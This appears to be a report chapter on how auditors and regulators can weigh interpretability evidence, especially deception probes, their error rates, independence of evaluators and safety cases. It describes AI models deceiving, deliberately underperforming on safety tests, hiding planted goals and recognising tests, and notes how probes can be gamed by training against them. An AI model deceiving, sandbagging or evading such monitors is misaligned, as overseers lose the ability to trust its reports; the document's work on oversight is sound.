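An interpretability team's competence is hard to establish because the field has no licensing exam or disciplinary body. A record of blind trials would be better evidence than a list of publications. Someone could give the team ten models, five of them with a deliberately planted behavior, and count both the planted behaviors it finds and the clean models it wrongly flags. The result would matter most if the planted behaviors resembled the one the auditor is investigating.

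To judge objectivity, the auditor would ask who pays the team, whether its members own shares in the developer, and who decides whether a bad result reaches her. Anthropic applies some of these criteria to its outside evaluators, who should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Social ties can also cast doubt on independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. METR's willingness to publish disagreements with Anthropic is some evidence that it is independent.

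The auditor has the most to work with when checking adequacy. She can draw 200 conversations from the shop's log and have the team run them instead of accepting the developer's sample. She can ask which model version the team tested, how often the feature fails to fire on known cases, and how the 0.1 per cent figure changes if the threshold moves. She can also compare the report with the shop's appeals. If 4 per cent of all customers successfully complained that the assistant had misdescribed the refund policy, she should not rely on the 0.1 per cent figure until someone explains the difference.

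An auditor can compare an actuary's estimate from last year with what the insurer paid in claims. Interpretability teams mostly lack such a check. For example, nobody will ever observe whether a model privately believed it was in a test. But a finding that predicts behaviour, such as more wrongful refusals after a particular remark, can build up a track record as an actuary's estimates do, so an auditor could reasonably give it more weight.

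### Regulators' own specialists

A regulator can demand access that voluntary assessors have to negotiate. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when other information is insufficient, or when it is investigating systemic risks after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission can request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means", including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Article 70 requires national authorities to have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI.

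An authority with the power to look still needs people who can interpret what they find. An interpretability specialist can usually earn far more at an AI company than in a public agency. The work is also expensive. The Hugging Face investigation took three experienced researchers, and by the end OpenAI was letting them process up to 400 million tokens a minute. An authority with two specialists and an ordinary budget could not do the same without the company's help. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of Anthropic's programme that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reports.

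Unlike most public bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute has enough technical staff to investigate Mythos 5 itself, though it did so by studying the model's behaviour and written reasoning. Most authorities will have to bring in outside specialists, as courts occasionally do when they appoint their own experts.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators station inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank can't send its supervisor away. A regulator could solve this by appointing METR or a similar group under its own legal powers. But there are few qualified evaluators, and AI companies already work with them. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Apollo Research had worked with OpenAI before its current pilot. A regulator that excluded everyone who had recently depended on an AI company for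 access might find very few qualified people left to appoint.

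## Statements an overseer could rely on

Independent specialists are scarce, so an auditor will often have only a written finding from the developer's own team. Some researchers want to let auditors and other non-experts question a model directly, without learning how it works inside. Others have set out what an explanation should contain before anyone relies on it.

### Letting subject experts ask the questions

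*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who asks a medical AI system whether a patient should have surgery, and then which biological factors it considered. An "investigator", a second model trained to answer questions about activations, replies that heart condition and age mattered most but that hair colour also counted. When the doctor objects to hair colour, a software agent chooses a way to remove its influence, permanently changes the medical system's weights and checks the result.

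Barez breaks this process into eight research questions. Four concern the explanation: how to form hypotheses about what drove an answer, find the responsible components, test the hypotheses, and express the result in the expert's terms. The other four concern how to correct the model, verify the correction, detect statements the model has made up, and make sure the correction lasts.

The most useful idea here for overseers is to judge an explanation by whether it helps an expert notice mistakes. Barez proposes planting errors in a model's predictions and counting how many the experts catch with the explanation, without it, and with only the model's own written reasoning. The test would also count correct predictions that the experts wrongly reject. An explanation that persuades a doctor to accept a wrong answer fails the test, even if the doctor is satisfied with it.

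Barez also limits how far anyone should trust the investigator. Researchers can measure how often it is right about hair colour if its training included cases where they knew whether hair colour mattered. They can't measure its accuracy on questions unlike any in its training. A developer could state that limit in one line of a report.

The permanent corrections are riskier, as another of Barez's examples shows. A patient has a cough and feels out of breath after a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. The explanation in the example is that the model gave too little weight to jet lag, and the system can steer it towards better answers in similar cases. But breathlessness after a long flight is a classic warning sign of a blood clot in the lung, which can kill. A doctor who accepted that explanation could make the model more dangerous for later patients with similar symptoms.

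The checking is also a problem, because the agent uses the investigator both to calculate the change and to test whether it worked. The new weights might pass that test while hair colour still affected the advice in some other way. Barez's plan to test the corrected model on varied patients would be more convincing. Each correction also creates a new version of the model, so an auditor would need new error rates. Barez presents all this as a research agenda, not a finished system.

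*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper for a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, sets out eight requirements along similar lines. Subject experts must define the safety property, and technical auditors must find and validate the relevant circuits. Explanations must include an estimate of their coverage, and auditors must verify that corrections last and don't cause side effects. The paper argues that current methods fail two of the requirements: finding circuits automatically in large models, and translating them faithfully into an expert's concepts with measured coverage.

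Coverage is the share of the behaviour that an explanation accounts for. Suppose a refund assistant wrongly refused 200 claims, and an analyst thinks it misread American dates. She rewrites the dates in all 200 conversations and reruns them, and the assistant now approves 140. Her explanation covers 70 per cent of the wrongful refusals. An auditor who read only "the assistant misreads American dates" might approve the product once the developer had fixed that fault, although the other 60 refusals had another cause.

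### What the best-known deception probe can support

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, at Apollo Research, trained deception probes on Llama 3.3 70B. They showed the model simple facts in identical wording, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be deceptive, so the probes had to learn from the effect of the instruction. They then tested the probes on a model concealing insider trading and on one deliberately underperforming in safety tests. In support of internal evidence, Seth and Sankarapu cite the finding that the probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

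The detection rate comes from staged scenarios, but the comparison transcripts were unrelated to deception, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). The 1 per cent rate therefore describes ordinary chat and may not hold for honest replies that look like deception, such as call-centre roleplay. The probe did separate deceptive from honest responses about equally well, but only in the scenarios tested.

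The test scenarios are also open to question. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out that the model in the insider-trading test plays a trading bot called Alpha, which has an elaborate persona. When Alpha lies to its boss, the model may be trying to deceive someone or may just be playing the part. They argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. Without such examples, nobody can measure how often a probe catches it. Chughtai had helped build the Apollo Research probes.

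Suppose the published rates do hold for a refund assistant, at the lower figure of 95 per cent. It writes 100,000 replies, and 1 in 1,000 is deceptive. The probe catches 95 of the 100 deceptive replies and wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. If $p$ is the share of replies that are deceptive, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f} = \frac{95}{95 + 999} \approx 9\%$$

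An auditor who assumed that every reply the probe flagged was deceptive would be wrong about ten times out of eleven. But staff who read all 1,094 flagged replies would find 95 deceptive ones, compared with about one if they read 1,094 replies chosen at random.

The 9 per cent also depends on how common deception is, which the shop doesn't know. If 1 reply in 100 were deceptive, about half the alarms would be correct, but if only 1 in 10,000 were, fewer than 1 per cent would be. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which concerns defences against faked audio and video, therefore recommends reporting the share of correct alarms for a range of plausible rates of deception.

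Raising a probe's threshold reduces false alarms but makes the probe miss more cases. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents. Its AUROC was 0.979, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It caught 56.8 per cent of cases with 2 per cent false alarms allowed, but only 18.9 per cent with 1 per cent allowed. A developer could truthfully report only the 0.979, and an auditor might then assume that the probe misses very little. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) more usefully reports that 24 per cent of the actions flagged by a probe for information leaks were real leaks. That share would also change if leaks were rarer than in the test.

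False-alarm rates don't transfer well between models. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tested deception probes on two Chinese models' answers about politically sensitive topics. The probe flagged 85.7 per cent of untruthful answers and 43 per cent of truthful ones on one model, compared with 68.7 per cent and 3.2 per cent on the other. At a false-alarm rate of 43 per cent, the shop's staff would have to read about 43,000 honest replies.

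### What silence shows

Before anyone runs the probe, the chance that a given reply is deceptive is 1 in 1,000. To show how much safer the customer is when the probe doesn't flag a reply, the table gives the chance that an unflagged reply is deceptive, still assuming 1 per cent false alarms.

| Share of this kind of deception that the probe catches | Deceptive replies missed, out of 100 | Chance that an unflagged reply is deceptive |
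|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 18.9% | 81 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 1% | 99 | 1 in 1,000 |

In the last row, the probe fires as often on honest replies as on deceptive ones, so a reply that doesn't trigger it is no more likely to be honest. An auditor who sees only that the probe didn't fire can't tell which row describes her case.

A probing method that did well in its original tests can do poorly on another model and other examples. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) used the Apollo Research recipe on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested the resulting probe on ten sets of examples. The average AUROC was 0.689, where guessing would score 0.5. On one set, in which models came under pressure to contradict facts they knew, it was 0.374, which is worse than guessing. On deliberate underperformance, where the original Llama probe had scored at least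 0.96, it was 0.518.

The probe also marked fiction as deceptive, and in one case a truthful answer. The model was playing a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and it answered truthfully about software faults in the 737 MAX. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may have reacted to the model telling the truth when its role called for a lie.

When a separate probe was trained on each set of examples, nine of the ten probes were nearly perfect on further examples from the same set, so the model's activations did contain the necessary information. A developer can probably build a good probe for a specific kind of deception it is worried about, but it has less reason to trust a general probe if it doesn't know which kind to look for.

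The strongest results so far come from looking only for knowing falsehoods, meaning statements that a model believes to be false. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) took this approach and trained larger probes on 163,016 transcripts. In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but researchers had planted it in only one of them, so one model was lying and the other was honest. The probe flagged 94 per cent of the lies and 3 per cent of the honest denials. Earlier probes had failed in this setting.

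This is close to the kind of case that makes people want internal evidence. If an auditor thought a model had a 10 per cent chance of having a particular goal, a denial that the probe did not flag should lower her estimate to about 0.7 per cent, provided the error rates held for her model. But she would have to ask about the right goal. The goals were also planted, and Hollinsworth and colleagues describe their training data as largely artificial. Their probe isn't meant to catch true statements that mislead, so an assistant could tell a customer that "most people don't pursue a claim like this" without the probe flagging it.

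### One finding written three ways

Suppose the refund assistant's developer trains a probe on false statements about refund terms. The probe flags 1,094 of October's 100,000 replies. Staff compare those replies with the order records and find 95 false statements. They also read 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged replies and find none.

It would be an overclaim to say, "Our lie detector is 99 per cent accurate and shows that the assistant is honest with 99.9 per cent of customers." The 99 per cent is only the share of honest replies that the probe does not flag. If 1 reply in 1,000 is a lie, a detector that flagged nothing would be 99.9 per cent accurate while missing every lie. The statement also counts every unflagged reply as honest.

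A caveat that is true of almost every finding in the field gives the auditor nothing to act on. The developer's lawyers might still prefer one, such as "Interpretability methods have known limitations, and readers should treat these preliminary results with caution."

A usable version could read:

> In October 2026 a probe flagged 1,094 of 100,000 replies by version 3.2 of the refund assistant. Order records showed that 95 of these contained false statements about refund terms. In earlier tests the probe caught 380 of 400 such statements. Staff read 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged replies and found no false statements, but about 100 could remain in the other unflagged replies. We have not tested the probe on true but misleading statements. We do not know why the assistant made the false statements, or whether it internally represented them as false.

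The figure of 100 comes from the rule that finding no cases in 3,000 replies leaves an upper limit of about 1 in 1,000. Applied to the 98,906 unflagged replies, that limit is about 100. The probe may therefore have caught only about half of October's false statements, despite catching 95 per cent in the tests. An auditor who reads this version can require the developer to contact the 95 customers and find out what went wrong, but she has no grounds for telling the public that the assistant doesn't deceive people.

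### A one-page template

The standard reporting form that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed does not appear to exist yet. The template below is new. It combines the research, court rules and audit practice, and nobody has tested it on overseers. The example entries are invented.

| Item | Example entry | Why the overseer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim and its kind | "Replies that the probe flags misstate refund terms more often than other replies do." This is a correlation, with no claim about cause or intention. | Non-specialists can easily read a correlation as a cause, or a label as a fact. |
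| Model version | 3.2, the version that customers used in October 2026 | Further training can change what an internal component does. |
| Method | Linear probe at layer 40, trained on 2,000 true and false replies about refunds | Two tools aimed at the same property can disagree. |
| Comparison with a null | The same method caught at most 12 per cent of false statements on 20 copies of the model with random weights. | Probes can appear to work on networks that have learned nothing. |
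| Error rates and where measured | Flagged 380 of 400 staged false statements, and 200 of 20,000 honest replies from the shop's own chats | Error rates can change greatly between models and kinds of text. |
| Modal share | 36 of 40 defensible versions of the probe supported the claim (90 per cent). | The developer might otherwise report only the version that suits it. |
| Causal test | Weakening the probe's direction did not change how often the assistant misstated the terms. | A probe can read information that the model doesn't use. |
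| Share of cases covered | English-language chats, which are 92 per cent of the total | Readers may apply a finding to cases that nobody tested. |
| Behavioural corroboration | Order records contradicted 95 of the 1,094 flagged replies. | An auditor can check this without understanding the probe. |
| Who replicated it | An outside evaluator trained a new probe on her own examples, and it caught 88 per cent. | Rerunning the same probe on the same texts can repeat the same mistake. |
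| What would overturn it | A new model version, or more than 3 per cent false alarms on a later month's chats | The overseer needs to know when to stop relying on the finding. |

Several of these items match guidelines that Lan and colleagues suggest for auditing interpretability research, such as running a method on null baselines, following a probe with an intervention, and reporting cases where the method failed. They also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. A developer could fill in every line of this template truthfully for a claim that is unimportant.

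Most findings published so far would leave some lines unfilled. Modal share would probably be the most common gap, because hardly anyone has measured it. "Not done" should be an acceptable entry, since a finding can justify reading some transcripts even if it is too weak to justify a fine. A blank is worse, because the overseer can't tell whether the developer skipped the test or withheld a result it disliked.

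### Where the finding fits in a safety case

A developer may present its evidence as part of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) gives the standard definition: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The argument has a main claim divided into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. Engineers in other safety-critical industries keep the case up to date from the start of development until they retire the system.

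The shop's main claim might be that fewer than 1 in 500 of the assistant's replies will misstate the refund terms over the next three months. October's figures support this. Staff found 95 false statements among the flagged replies, and at most about 99 remained among the others. The total is therefore at most about 194 in 100,000 replies, or 1 in 515.

This estimate does not depend on the probe detecting deception. Staff read every flagged reply and a random sample of the rest, so the limit would be valid even if the probe had flagged replies at random. The probe also did little to improve the estimate. If staff had read 4,094 replies at random and found four false statements, the limit would have been about 1 in 450. The probe did help staff find 95 customers to contact, whereas random reading would have found about four.

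This is a good way to use an immature method in a safety case. If someone discredits the probe, the shop loses an efficient way to find affected customers but keeps its limit on the error rate. If the developer had instead argued that the assistant was safe because the probe found no intention to deceive, one untested kind of deception could undermine the main claim.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls doubts that could undermine a safety case "defeaters" and discusses how to decide which to resolve first. The template's last line lists defeaters for one finding. For the shop, the most important defeater is a model update, because October's replies came from version 3.2 and the main claim is about the next three months.

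A board could approve a sound safety case without understanding it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that the decision-maker write a statement of her own understanding. She would have to show that she can explain the case, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. She would also list what she doesn't understand and say whether it matters.

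A director of the shop could admit that she doesn't know how a probe works. An assessor might then ask her what would happen to the 1 in 515 limit if the probe fired at random. If she can explain why the limit would still hold, she understands the part her decision depends on. Barrett and colleagues applied their method to two scenarios, one of them about a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, but they have not yet tried their tests on real decision-makers. They also note that frontier AI developers don't currently give customers a safety case for the underlying model, which the shop would need to rule out failures more serious than wrong refund terms.

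### Matching findings to uses

The table below matches six kinds of finding to four things an overseer might want to do. It is also a new synthesis. Setting a condition means making approval depend on a result.

| Finding | Open an inquiry | Support other evidence | Set a condition | Prove absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A labelled feature fired | Yes | Weakly, once someone has read a random sample of the cases | No | No |
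| A probe score passed its threshold | Yes | Yes, with error rates from similar cases | Yes, if both sides fix the probe, threshold and cases in advance | No |
| A natural-language readout mentioned a concern | Yes | Weakly, if the theme recurs and another method agrees | Not yet | No |
| A circuit appears to explain a behaviour | Yes | Only if most defensible analyses agree and it predicts new cases | No | No |
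| Changing the model's internals changed its behaviour | Yes | Yes, with a control such as a random change | Yes | No |
| A search found nothing | No | Yes, for a named property that the tool usually detects | Only alongside other tests | No |

Labelled features get the least weight because both the label and the threshold can mislead. They can still justify an inquiry, since reading a hundred transcripts takes little effort.

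Overseers can rely more on probe scores because researchers can measure their errors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes complemented ordinary text classifiers in detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, though both had trouble when the inputs changed. However, if a model's release depends on one known probe, the developer might train the model until the probe stops flagging it, without making the model more honest. An outside evaluator could guard against this by keeping a second probe that the developer never sees.

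Readouts are useful for deciding what to investigate, but without a known error rate a regulator would have no sound basis for choosing a limit. If a condition were based on circuits instead, Mahale's results suggest that two competent analysts could disagree about whether a model had met it.

Interventions do best in the table because their results show up in behaviour. A regulator could require a developer to repeat its misconduct tests while suppressing the model's recognition that it is being tested, and to repeat them again with something random suppressed as a control. The regulator could then set a limit on the rate of misconduct without interpreting any features. A low rate would be more reassuring than the same rate in an ordinary test, but it would not prove that the model had no hidden objective, because the model might still have partly recognised that it was being tested.

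Seth and Sankarapu mark internal evidence as "needed" for claims that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive. Even if they are right, it may not be enough, and no finding in the table can prove that hidden objectives or deception are absent. A search that finds nothing can still support a narrower statement. Suppose a probe has caught 94 per cent of lies about planted goals in models like the one under review. A developer could then report that the model denied having a particular goal, that the probe did not flag the denial, and that nobody has tested the probe on goals that were not planted. An auditor could use that statement if she also knew which goals nobody had asked the model about.
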